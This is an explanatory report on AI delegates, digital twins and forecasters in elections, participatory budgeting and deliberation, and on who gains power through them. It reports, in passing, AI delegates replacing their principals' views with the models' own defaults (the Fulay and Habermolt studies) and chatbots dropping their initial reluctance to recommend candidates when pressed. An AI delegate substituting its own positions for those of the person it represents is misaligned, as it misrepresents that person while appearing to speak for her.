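# AI delegates and AI forecasters in collective decisions: who gains power, what happens to human judgement, and the safeguards proposed

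## Delegating votes and forecasts: the basic ideas

Groups settle questions by voting, deliberating and pooling forecasts. People now hand parts of all three to AI systems, which may research candidates, recommend a vote, cast one, or estimate how likely a future event is. Most of these systems run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge quantities of text to produce more text. The public knows these models mainly through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

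Before California's 2026 primary, Robert Siebelink, a 54-year-old Democrat from Corona, faced a ballot with 61 candidates for governor and a string of smaller races. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026), he uploaded the ballot to Claude, asked which candidates best matched his values, narrowed the governor's race to two candidates and asked how to vote tactically. He finished in under half an hour. Rikki Powers, a voter in Baltimore, delegated less. He asked Claude for bullet points on each candidate, checked some of the links and filled in his ballot from the summary. Siebelink could, in principle, have delegated more by letting the software complete the ballot without him.

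A committee that needs a forecast has a similar range of choices. Suppose a city's finance committee must decide in March whether to budget for running a new tram line from the following January. The decision depends on whether the builders will finish on time. The members could ask an AI system to find the records of comparable projects, ask it for a probability to compare with their own guesses, or adopt its probability as the committee's forecast without further discussion.

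### Four roles

An AI system that only informs people gives them facts and summaries to weigh for themselves. An AI adviser recommends a vote or a judgement, which a human accepts or rejects. An AI delegate votes or deliberates on behalf of a person or institution, called its principal. An AI forecaster estimates the probabilities of future events, and a group may treat its forecast as one estimate among several or adopt it as the group's own.

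In practice, chatbots can go from informing voters to advising them. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters posed as three different New York voters and asked five chatbots for candidate recommendations. All five declined at first. After the reporters wrote that they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list, Claude, ChatGPT, Meta AI and SpaceX's Grok each named candidates who fit the voter's stated politics within two or three prompts. Only Gemini continued to decline. In 2024, *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, had described more consistent restraint, when ChatGPT and its rivals typically gave carefully balanced answers to direct political questions and reminded users that they held no opinions.

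Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), an April 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults, found that 63% were not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate.

### Where the power goes

Someone who asks a chatbot only for information still makes the decision, but the company behind the chatbot has some influence over it, because the company's choices affect which sources the answer uses and what it presents as the main issue. In Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), for example, Claude summarized a California ballot measure on campaign finance as giving candidates more funding choices. The reporter, who had covered the subject for years, thought the measure was about big money in politics. A voter could find nothing false in Claude's summary and still misunderstand what the measure is mainly about.

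Outsiders can also influence what chatbots say. NPR reported that campaigns now write material specifically so that chatbots will repeat it. The effect on any one reader may be slight, but Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that even weak biases could shift the distribution of political beliefs when so many people consult the same few models.

Using AI to inform voters can still be worthwhile. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an AI voter guide built on nonpartisan data from the election website Ballotpedia and tested on 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 campaign. Those who used it reported a closer match between their policy preferences and their chosen candidates than people who relied on their usual sources. However, the team was testing its own product and had chosen the source material carefully. A general chatbot that searches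 the web may not use such carefully chosen sources.

When an AI system gives voting advice, it also translates a person's values into a choice of candidate. The Philadelphia Inquirer described how Mia Taylor, a liberal voter in Los Angeles, wanted to stop a Republican from reaching the mayoral run-off. Claude advised voting for the incumbent rather than a city council member. That advice depended on a tactical guess about which of the two needed the vote more, which Taylor could have asked about or ignored. The Republican lost, and both of the other candidates advanced.

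A principal with an AI delegate loses that last chance to say no, unless she inspects each vote before it is cast. She can still give instructions beforehand, read the record afterwards, and withdraw. The delegate's developers decide how it interprets instructions, and an update to the model may change thousands of votes in one afternoon. The instructions may also come from someone other than the person whose interests are at stake, as when a fund manager instructs software that votes on shares held for savers. Rymon (2025) argues similarly in *Of the People, By the Algorithm*, a review of research on AI and representation, that automating government decisions requires translating political goals into technical parameters, and that whoever translates them gains power. Delegating a vote to another person is older than AI, and liquid democracy also lets the recipient pass it on.

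Delegating a forecast seems to give away less power than delegating a vote, because the tram committee still makes the choice and hands over only a judgement of fact. How much less depends on the committee's rules. If it has resolved to fund the line whenever the probability of timely completion exceeds 70%, a forecaster that raises its estimate from 68% to 72% has decided that the line will be funded.

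### Following instructions and using judgement

Political theorists have long asked how far representatives should obey the people they represent. Edmund Burke told the electors of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them if he gives it up to their opinion. James Madison expressed the usual worry about that view in the Federalist Papers: "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." A representative who follows instructions is usually called a "delegate", and one who exercises judgement is called a "trustee". Because an AI delegate can be of either type, the terms "instructed representation" and "independent representation" cause less confusion.

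Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two in simulation. They had GPT-4o write biographies for 100 imaginary Americans and then asked four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, to vote for these people on policy proposals. In the instructed condition the model simply predicted how the person would vote. In the independent condition it estimated how well off the person would be after a "yes" and after a "no". One version of this asked for a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods and added them up with a discount:

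$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^{t}u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the score for period $t$, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The model voted for whichever option had the higher total. Suppose "yes" scores 30 in the first period and 70 in each of the next five, while "no" scores 50 throughout. With $\alpha = 1$ the totals are 380 and 300, so the vote is yes. With $\alpha = 0.2$ they are about 47 and 62, so the vote is no. The voter's circumstances are the same in both cases, so in this example whoever sets $\alpha$ determines the vote.

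On contested issues, independent judgement weighted towards the long term moved votes closer to the position each model took when asked without a voter profile. GPT-4o's agreement with that default rose from 63% of votes under instruction to 83% under independent judgement, and average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The effect differed sharply by party: agreement with the default rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican profiles, but fell slightly for Democratic profiles, from 92% to 86%. Where experts largely agree, such as on vaccination or carbon emissions, independent judgement mostly moved votes towards the experts' position, which is the argument for using it. The voters were invented, so nobody could check whether even the instructed votes were right. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and the sizes of these shifts may not carry over to current systems. However,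 newer models still seem likely to base their answers partly on their own default positions when asked what is good for a voter.

A delegate cannot rely on its instructions alone, because sooner or later it will meet a question its principal never considered. Say a tenant tells her delegate to support cheaper housing and oppose new taxes, and the ballot then includes a tax on empty flats to pay for public housing. Her instructions now conflict, so the delegate cannot simply follow them. It could abstain, which wastes her vote, or ask her, which is better if there is time but defeats the purpose of delegating if it happens on every measure. Otherwise it has to judge what she would want. But without any instructions, little would hold that judgement to her values rather than the model's. So she needs instructions that bind wherever they apply, some latitude for the delegate where they don't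 settle the question, and notice of which votes it decided using that latitude. Fulay and colleagues likewise argue that systems should make any such deference to the delegate's judgement explicit to users.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

What happens to the group when many of its members lean on AI systems is a separate matter, and the usual starting point is a result that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets it out. A group chooses by majority between two options, one of which is correct. The theorem has two conditions:

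- Competence: each voter has the same probability $p$ of being right, and $p$ is greater than one half.
- Independence: whether one voter is right has no bearing on the chance that another is.

Given both, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group and approaches certainty. For an odd number of voters $n$ it is

$$P=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,p^{k}(1-p)^{n-k}$$

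If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, with a standard deviation of about 16. A correct majority needs 501 votes, so the group goes wrong only when the count falls more than three standard deviations below its average. The majority is therefore right about 99.9% of the time. By the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, the majority's accuracy passes 80% with only 71 voters if each is right 55% of the time, but it takes 1,771 voters if each is right 51% of the time.

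Both conditions matter. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right in fewer than one case in a thousand. If they all copy a single adviser who is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time. Between full independence and full copying, the loss of accuracy depends on how strongly the voters' errors correlate.

Even with a secret ballot, voters' errors may not be independent, because people who never speak to one another may have read the same misleading report and so tend to make the same mistake. One can try to repair the theorem by holding such common causes fixed, for example by considering only trials in which the key witness lied convincingly. The jurors' remaining errors may well be independent within that set, but the jurors are probably wrong more often than right, so the theorem's competence condition fails. The Stanford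 Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this tension between independence and competence as fundamental. It rejects the claim that huge groups become infallible but keeps the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better than small ones.

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The committee's question has one, because the tram line will either open on time or not. Averaging several people's probabilities also relies on their errors cancelling out. The theorem is harder to apply to elections. Voters can be mistaken about a candidate's record or about which candidate is closest to their own views, but where they simply want different things, there is no correct answer for the majority to find.

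### Reliance that can and cannot be checked

Epistemic dependence is reliance on another person's judgement that one cannot, or no longer does, check for oneself. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, described two people, A and B. A has investigated a claim and has evidence for it. B has no such evidence, only good reasons to believe that A has investigated. B may be unable to repeat A's work, assess it, or even understand it. Hardwig still considered B's belief rational, because people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. B can consult other experts about A, but then B depends on them too. When B has no way of finding out who the experts are, "rational deference becomes impossible."

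On this account, relying on an AI system is reasonable as long as the person still has grounds for trusting it. David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, used AI to pick school board candidates, then checked his choices with friends who followed local politics more closely and so served as Hardwig's second expert. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Tyler Black, a Nashville voter who checks one chatbot against another. This is a weaker test because two models may make the same mistake, and Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR he had seen no evidence that it works. Batista also noted that the companies do not disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models select sources. A voter who cannot see how a model works and does not check its answers elsewhere has little basis for trusting them.

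Forecasts, unlike recommended votes, can be checked against what happens. The tram committee can keep a record of the system's predictions and their outcomes, and a long, good record is a reason to trust the system even if no member understands its method. Philosophers disagree about how much any of this should trouble us. In *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, Ahlstrom-Vij (2016) asked whether handing over both the collection and the processing of information in itself harms a person's ability to acquire true beliefs.

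Relying on a machine can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept its output with too little scrutiny, and to deskilling, the loss of a person's own ability after handing over a task. Rymon links the two, arguing that people who rubber-stamp a system's decisions eventually lose the ability to do the task or to oversee it. In Rymon's account, oversight is hard even before this happens, because people have to monitor a system designed to outperform them.

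### Four questions for every case

The system may follow the preferences of its principal, those of whoever wrote its instructions, or the model's own defaults. These may differ on hard questions even if they agree on easy ones.

Another question is who can change the AI system that people rely on. *ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (CITP, 2026) reports preliminary results from a Princeton study that put election questions to ChatGPT through ordinary users' accounts before and after the November 2026 midterms. The share of answers that named a better-matching candidate rose from 2 in 576 before the election to 34 in 616 after it. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, the official voting-information source that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT; afterwards, none did. The later questions used the past tense, which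 may explain part of the difference. But users had no say in which sources ChatGPT cited, and most would have had no way of noticing the change.

When a thousand people's errors come from separate sources, the errors can cancel out and make the group's combined judgement very accurate. If everyone relies on the same AI model, the group may be no more accurate than the model.

The tram committee could test whether its members can still decide without the forecaster by switching it off for a month and seeing what they come up with.

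## Predicting how citizens would vote: Brazil 2022 and simulated budget elections

In a 2018 talk, César Hidalgo, a researcher at the Center for Collective Learning in Toulouse and Budapest, proposed giving every citizen a software agent to vote on their behalf, an idea he calls augmented democracy. In an ordinary election, a voter chooses between a few parties or candidates, each with a fixed bundle of policies, and she may well dislike part of the bundle she votes for. Voting on each policy separately would avoid that, but few people have time to study hundreds of proposals. Under augmented democracy, she answers a limited number of questions herself, and a model of her preferences, called a digital twin, predicts her answers to the rest.

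Each citizen would control her own twin, whereas an AI politician would be one system acting for everybody. Several groups have tried to get an AI politician elected, without much success. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) reports that an "AI Mayor" in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, won 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022. A twin's predictions could count as the citizen's vote, or a government could use them only to estimate what the public wants. Both uses depend on the predictions being accurate, which Gudiño and colleagues tested with data from Brazil.

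### The Brazilian experiment

During Brazil's 2022 presidential campaign, the website Brazucracia showed volunteers pairs of policy proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. One pair set investment in clean energy, which both candidates supported, against a stronger programme of subsidised pharmacies, which only Lula proposed. The 67 proposals made 2,211 possible pairs. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices, an average of about 33 each. That is about 1.5% of the possible pairs, so a digital twin would have to predict a participant's choices on the rest.

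Gudiño and colleagues used half of the participants for training and the other half for testing. For each choice in the training set, they wrote a short text with the participant's age, sex, education, location and political orientation, the two proposals, and the one the participant picked. They entered every pair in both orders, because language models tend to favour an option for its position in the text. They then fine-tuned six existing models, continuing their training on these texts and adjusting about 12% of the parameters. Finally, they used each model to predict the choices of the other half of the participants. Because these participants were not in the training data, a model could not score well just by memorising answers.

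In this main test, the model received only a demographic description of each test participant. Two liberal 26-year-old men with master's degrees living in Rio de Janeiro would have had the same twin. The test therefore measured how well a model can guess what a certain type of person would choose, rather than how well it can model an individual.

Meta's LLaMA-2 was right 76.7% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo 70.4%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Two other small models, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, were right a little over 69% of the time, and BERT, an older and simpler language model, 50.8%. The first version of the study by Gudiño and colleagues gave a range of 69 to 76% in its summary and reported that the models predicted liberal and college-educated participants more accurately than others. The published version added two models and dropped the range from the summary, though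 the text still gives the individual accuracies. Both gaps appear in all six models. An earlier finding that most of the models predicted women better than men held up less well, since three of the six did better on women and two on men.

The gap between liberals and conservatives remained when Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so having more liberals in the data does not fully explain it.

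They also compared the models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants will always choose a proposal from Lula's programme over one that is not in it, and that conservatives will do the same for Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants picked a proposal from Lula's programme, every model was right at least 80% of the time, against 71% for the bundle rule. The models were also right between 65 and 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same programme, a case for which the bundle rule makes no prediction.

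The three comparisons that the models lost all involved liberals who preferred a proposal of Bolsonaro's. This is a little worrying, because a twin improves on party voting only if it can predict when someone will disagree with her own side. The bundle rule is also a fairly easy baseline to beat, since it ignores that some proposals are popular with nearly everybody. A stronger baseline would always predict whichever proposal most people in the training set preferred. Some of the models were also unreliable in a more basic way, in some cases giving the same answer to the same question less than 70% of the time when the two proposals swapped places.

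### Estimating what the whole group wants

The results were more encouraging for the group than for individuals. To rank the proposals, Gudiño and colleagues calculated a win rate for each of them:

$$W_i=\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}}{\sum_j (w_{ij}+w_{ji})}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times people chose proposal $i$ over proposal $j$. A proposal that wins 60 of its 100 comparisons has a win rate of 0.6. The researchers then measured how closely the win rates from a small random sample of participants matched those from all 267. They used $R^2$, the square of the correlation between the two sets of win rates, where 100% is a perfect match.

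A sample of 5% of the 267 participants, or about 13 people, gave an $R^2$ of about 30%. When Gudiño and colleagues trained a model on those 13 people and added its predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants, the figure rose to about 75%. When the sample was a quarter of the participants, adding predictions raised it by 7 to 10 percentage points. The predictions helped only when the sample was below roughly 30% of the participants. The participants were volunteers on a website, and the researchers say they were not estimating the views of Brazilians in general.

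Other variants of the experiment suggest how to improve the twins. Predictions improved when the model had some of a person's earlier choices as well as her demographics. Fine-tuned models also did better than a model simply given a summary of the preferred candidate's programme, so they had apparently learned something beyond party lines. Combining the six models' predictions by vote did not beat the single models, perhaps because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

 

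All six models are now old, and there is little newer evidence on this exact test. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), presents the Brazilian results with the same six models. Stronger models would probably make fewer errors such as changing an answer when the options are reordered. But no model can tell apart two people whose descriptions are identical, so beyond some point better twins will need more information about each person.

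### Budget votes with many options

In participatory budgeting, a city lets residents propose projects and vote on which ones to fund. Voting on these projects is harder for a twin than choosing between two proposals, because there may be dozens of projects, and the ballot may ask voters to score them or divide points among them.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2026) compared simulated voters with real ones in both simple and complicated votes. The 2024 preprint by Majumdar and colleagues describes more than 50,000 simulated voters in 363 elections, but these came from only five sets of human votes. Three were surveys of American voters from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections. In the fourth, 3,314 people in the Swiss city of Aarau judged five hypothetical projects. The fifth was Aarau's real budget vote of 2023, in which residents divided 10 points among at least three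 of 33 projects. Of those voters, 505 had given enough personal information to be simulated. The researchers reached 363 elections by rerunning the five sets with different models, ballot formats, personal details and counting rules. Most of the simulated voters were Americans choosing between two candidates, the easiest task.

The models, which were not fine-tuned, received a description of each voter and instructions for filling in the ballot. To score a simulated ballot, the researchers broke it into pairs of options and checked what share of the pairs agreed with the human's ballot. Average agreement was 84.5% for the US elections, 28% for the five hypothetical projects and 5.7% for the 33 real projects.

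The last figure, 5.7%, is very low. Suppose a voter approves three of the 33 projects. Her ballot then contains 90 pairs in which she prefers an approved project to an unapproved one. If agreement means the share of those pairs that the twin reproduces, a twin that picked three projects at random would score about 8.5% on average. The comparison is rough because the 5.7% is an average over several ballot formats, some of which are harder to match by chance. Still, it suggests that the twins in the real budget vote were poor at predicting which projects their voters wanted.

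Part of the explanation is that a long ballot offers many more ways to be wrong. Some personal details also mattered more than others. Leaving out people's stated preferences for types of project, such as parks or care for the elderly, reduced agreement by 18.1%, while leaving out their political interests reduced it by only 3.5%. Knowing that someone is left-wing helps a lot in predicting her vote for president but little in predicting whether she wants a new playground.

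The models were also inconsistent across ballot formats. Their choices agreed between 71 and 76% of the time, compared with 97% for humans. That comparison somewhat overstates human consistency. In the real vote, Majumdar and colleagues derived each person's simpler ballots from the points that person had given, so the ballots were almost bound to agree.

These results include some newer models because the team collected a second round of data between April and August 2025. GPT-4o mini agreed with individual voters more often than GPT-3.5 did, but only by 4.85%. An ordinary neural network, trained to predict ballots from the same personal details, did slightly better than any of the language models.

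### How equal shares limits the damage

The simulated voters reproduced the overall result much better than they reproduced individual ballots, and the size of the difference depended on the aggregation rule. The usual rule in participatory budgeting funds the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. Majumdar and colleagues call it "utilitarian greedy". They compared it with two rules that aim for proportional representation: Phragmén's sequential rule and the method of equal shares, which Aarau used for its real vote.

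Equal shares divides the budget equally among the voters, and each voter's share can go only to projects she voted for. Say 100 residents are deciding how to spend €100,000, so each has €1,000. Sixty live in the west and want a skate park for €60,000, and 55 of them also want a sports hall for €40,000. The other 40 live in the east and want a playground for €30,000. The greedy rule funds the skate park and the sports hall, and the east gets nothing. Under equal shares, the western residents each spend their full €1,000 on the skate park, so they have nothing left for the sports hall. The eastern residents then pay €750 each for the playground.

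Now suppose twins vote for the eastern residents, and ten of the 40 twins choose the skate park by mistake. The other 30 can still pay €1,000 each, so the town still builds the playground. A cheap project needs only enough supporters to cover its cost, and a moderate number of errors won't change whether it has them. Under the greedy rule, a project must get more votes than the others competing for the last of the money, so a few errors can change which one is funded when the vote is close.

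In the Aarau simulations, results under the proportional rules matched the human result 69.9% of the time on average, 31.6% higher than under the greedy rule. Equal shares tends to fund many more projects, which makes agreement easier. When the researchers counted only as many winners as the greedy rule produced, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

With 80% of voters missing in Aarau, equal shares still kept 84% of the winning projects. If cheap projects win almost regardless of who votes, a close match between the human and simulated results is weak evidence that the twins represent anybody. Repeating the count with random ballots would help test this by showing how many of the same projects still win. Equal shares does seem to protect a budget from inaccurate twins, but it may do so partly by making individual votes matter less.

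### Delegates for people who miss a vote

Majumdar and colleagues tested a more modest use of twins, replacing only the absent voters. They chose Aarau voters who resembled likely abstainers because they had poor digital skills, little political engagement or low trust in institutions. They deleted these voters' ballots, which changed the result, and had GPT-3.5 vote in their place. Under equal shares, twins for 94 of the 126 least engaged voters recovered up to 50% more of the lost agreement with the original result than twins for randomly chosen voters did. The advantage was about 40% for voters with poor digital skills and 25% for those with low trust.

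However, these "abstainers" had all voted, because the test needed their ballots to compare with the twins' votes. The 252 people in the test had also filled in surveys before and after the vote. A resident who ignored the city's letters would have left neither a ballot nor a survey from which to build a twin, and may differ from the less engaged members of this rather engaged group.

*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) studies groups that vote repeatedly. Some voting rules give more weight to people who have lost often, so that a minority gets its way some of the time. Absences disrupt these rules. Under one of them, Perpetual Consensus, everyone starts with a weight of 1 and gains 1 after each round, and the supporters of the winning option then share a deduction. If the rule treats an absent voter as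 approving nothing, she avoids the deduction, so after missing five rounds she returns with a weight of 6 and far more influence than someone who took part throughout.

Shah and colleagues simulated 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and 6 in a minority, who chose one of five options in each of 50 rounds. They mention participatory budgeting as a possible use, though a real budget vote would select several projects at once. Each option had five features, such as cost-effectiveness and feasibility, and a voter approved an option if

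$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} w_k x_k+\varepsilon>\tau$$

where $x_k$ is the option's score on feature $k$, $w_k$ is how much the voter cares about that feature, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\tau$ is her threshold for approval. When a voter was absent, a delegate estimated her weights and threshold from her past approvals and voted accordingly. It was a simple statistical model, with no language model involved, and it acted for one person only, so nobody could accumulate other people's votes as can happen in liquid democracy.

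With these delegates, voters' influence was about as equal as under full turnout, and nobody waited much longer for a result they approved of. This stopped being true once voters were absent more than half of the time, because the delegates had too few real votes to learn from. Under plain approval voting, where the option with the most approvals wins, absence sometimes made results fairer, because the minority could win a round when enough of the majority stayed away. Delegates for the absent majority would remove those occasional wins, so whether delegates make results fairer depends on the voting rule.

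The simulation made the delegates' task fairly easy, because the invented voters decided by the same kind of formula that the delegates were fitting to their behaviour, and their preferences never changed. Real voters are probably harder to predict.

### Uneven errors can reverse a result

These studies all report averages, which can hide the errors that decide a vote. Suppose 1,000 people each have a twin, and 480 of the people favour a proposal while 520 oppose it. If people voted for themselves, the proposal would fail. The table shows what happens with two sets of twins.

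| | Equally accurate for both sides | More accurate for supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for supporters | 75% | 80% |
| Accuracy for opponents | 75% | 70% |
| Supporters recorded in favour | 360 | 384 |
| Opponents recorded in favour | 130 | 156 |
| Total recorded in favour | 490 | 540 |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 74.8% |
| Result | Fails | Passes |

The two sets of twins are almost equally accurate overall, but the second passes a proposal that most people oppose. The first set wrongly counts 120 supporters as opponents and 130 opponents as supporters, so the errors nearly cancel out. The second set wrongly counts 96 supporters as opponents and 156 opponents as supporters, which adds 60 votes to the proposal's total. How the errors are split between the two sides can therefore matter more than average accuracy.

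These counts are averages. If the errors are independent, the actual count has a standard deviation of about 14, so the equally accurate twins would still pass the proposal by accident about 22% of the time. With a million people and the same proportions, the equally accurate twins would almost certainly get the result right, but the uneven ones would almost certainly get it wrong, because errors that favour one side don't cancel out, however large the group is.

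Even twins that are equally accurate for supporters and opponents can produce the wrong result when a proposal needs more than a simple majority. Twins that are right 75% of the time halve every margin, so 70% support becomes 60%. A constitutional change that needs two thirds of the vote would then fail, even though enough citizens supported it.

In the Brazilian study, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, which gives some reason to expect uneven errors. On a proposal that divides people along those lines, the better-predicted side would tend to gain votes. If 520 mostly conservative people favoured a proposal and 480 mostly liberal people opposed it, twins with 70% accuracy for the supporters and 80% for the opponents would record only 460 votes in favour. In a real system, the accuracy gap may be smaller than ten points, or conservatives may be predicted better on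 some questions, but overall accuracy alone would not reveal the gap.

Researchers can correct the total if they know how accurate the twins are on each side. In the uneven case above, the true number of supporters is $(540-0.3\times1000)/(0.8+0.7-1)=480$. To find those accuracies, they must ask a random sample of people how they would really vote, and repeat this for each proposal because the gap between the two accuracies may change with the subject. The correction also doesn't make the individual twins any more accurate. It makes sense for estimating public opinion, but the result can hardly be described as each citizen having voted.

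### Voting for people who have not voted

The best argument for twins is that the alternative is often no representation. Turnout in participatory budgeting is usually very low, and people who stay away because they are ill, busy or bad with computers don't have the same preferences as people who turn up. Leaving an absent person's ballot blank treats her as having no preference, which is also a guess. Shah and colleagues argue that absent voters haven't given up their right to influence the result, because many had no real choice about being absent. If a twin's guess is better than a blank, and its errors don't favour one side, the group's decision should be closer to what its members want.

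The main objection is that a predicted vote is not consent. When someone votes, she authorises a decision as well as giving information about her preferences, and an accurate prediction supplies only the information. Someone who didn't vote may also have abstained on purpose, to protest against the options or because she thought better-informed people should decide. Majumdar and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say they do not advocate replacing people who choose to abstain, and they limit their case to people who want to take part but face a barrier. But they count distrust of institutions as a barrier, and a resident who doesn't vote because she distrusts the city council may be especially unlikely to want the council's software to vote in her name.

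Asking people to opt in would solve much of this, but it would also reduce the benefit, because people who never respond to the city would probably not respond to that request either.

A twin also bases its votes on past opinions. Someone who opposed a new cycle path two years ago may have changed her mind after talking to her neighbours, but the twin would keep voting against cycle paths until it received new information. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such changes, and note that people in participatory budgeting discuss projects and influence each other. The problem could get worse with use, because the more often a twin votes for someone, the fewer real votes there are to update it with.

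Like other AI delegates, twins give power to their developers, who also choose which personal details a twin takes into account. Gudiño and colleagues note that some of the models they tested had undisclosed training data, and that one depended on support from the government of Abu Dhabi. They hope that competition between suppliers will reduce the risk of manipulation, because citizens could switch to another model. But a citizen can only use that choice well if she notices that her twin is voting badly, and she is unlikely to check hundreds of votes that she delegated because she had no time for them. She also couldn't easily find out why her twin voted badly, since nobody can yet explain well why these models prefer one proposal to another.

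Majumdar and colleagues suggest that AI representation should be temporary and should aim to bring absent voters back. A city could do this by letting each twin expire unless the citizen it represents occasionally votes in person. This would keep the twin's information up to date and give the citizen regular chances to withdraw, but people who never vote would lose their twins.

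## Habermolt: agents that deliberate for their users

Digital twins only answer questions that somebody else has written. In a deliberation, people also suggest answers, hear objections and sometimes change their minds. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. Each agent is one person's AI delegate. It writes an opinion on her behalf, may propose a statement for the group to agree on, and ranks the statements that other agents propose. Low and colleagues call this AI-delegated deliberation.

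Earlier systems mostly used AI as a mediator. In the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, people write their own opinions, a model drafts a statement that the whole group might support, and people criticise the draft before the model revises it. A mediator like this can handle many contributions, but people still have to write them.

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, first presented at a workshop in 2023, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model could write some of those contributions instead. They defined a good representative as one that leads the group to an outcome its members value as much as the one they would have reached themselves, even if it uses different words. Using 1,662 mediated discussions among people in the UK, they trained models to write the participants' critiques but kept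 the opinions people had written. The resulting group statements scored about as well as those based on the real critiques, but the scores came from a model that predicted people's agreement, and no participant checked the results. An AI judge also found little difference when a single critique was replaced, even by one from a model not trained for the task, apparently because the mediator tended to disregard unusual critiques. A representative can therefore do well on this kind of test simply because the person's own critique would have had little effect. Jarrett and colleagues intended their models for simulations and did not advocate using them in place of people.

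### From an interview to a group statement

A Habermolt agent starts by interviewing its user in a chat. It saves what it learns in a "memory", a plain text document that it uses in every later discussion. The agent looks through the open discussions on a schedule the user sets, and joins those where it judges it knows enough about her views. The user doesn't have to be present, or even know that the discussion exists. She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.

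Say a father has told his agent that he worries about his children's mental health but distrusts government bans. The agent finds a discussion on whether to ban social media for under-15s, a real topic on Habermolt, and writes two to four sentences in his name. Its instructions require a clear position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second, with no hedging or presenting both sides. If the agent's memory doesn't make his view clear, it should say that he has no clear position.

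Agents can read everyone's opinions and propose a consensus statement when they judge that an important position is missing. Each agent then ranks all the proposed statements by how well they fit its user's values, and the website picks a winner by the Schulze method, which compares the statements in pairs. If most agents prefer one statement to each of its rivals, that statement wins. If the majority preferences form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method compares the strength of the chains of victories that link the statements.

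The discussion has no rounds and no automatic end. When a new statement arrives, the website inserts it in the middle of every existing ranking and recalculates the winner. Low and colleagues call this an unbiased starting position, but it makes an immediate win hard, because most agents will usually have the current winner in the top half of their rankings. The new statement usually can't win until agents rank it again.

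Users can inspect and edit everything their agent produces: the memory, the opinions, the rankings and the proposed statements. They can also ask the agent to rewrite an opinion, or withdraw it. The website recalculates the group's result after every edit. Once a week it emails each user about the one recent action of their agent's that a language model considers most likely to misrepresent them.

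### What the agents wrote

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, about 15 per agent. Low and colleagues do not report the users' ages, countries or politics. These users chose to join an experimental website, so there is little reason to treat them as representative of any wider public.

To test representation, the researchers scored how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with identical texts scoring 1. Opinions that agents wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, while those that followed an interview on the topic were more varied, averaging 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with "Technical safety governance is". Nearly all of those agents had what the researchers counted as a substantial memory, though the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

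Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's. Some users connected agents that they ran themselves, probably on a wider range of models, but these agents' opinions were just as similar to each other (0.747). Low and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' defaults were replacing what the agents knew about their users.

That seems plausible, but similarity is an indirect measure. People may agree on some topics, and a varied set of opinions can still misrepresent users. Only 33 of the 906 opinions in the comparison followed a topic interview, and the users who chose to be interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. Asking users to rate opinions written with and without an interview would be a better test.

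### Bland agreement

Low and colleagues compared ten ways of aggregating opinions into a group statement, using the same ten deliberations for each. Two AI judges, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the statements. To assess how representative a statement was, the judge read each agent's memory and opinion and decided whether that statement or a baseline suited the agent's user better. A single model had written the baseline from all the opinions. The judge also rated how actionable each statement was, from 1 for a pure principle to 5 for something close to a drafted law.

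| Method | Wins against baseline, GPT judge | Wins against baseline, Claude judge | Actionability, GPT judge | Actionability, Claude judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
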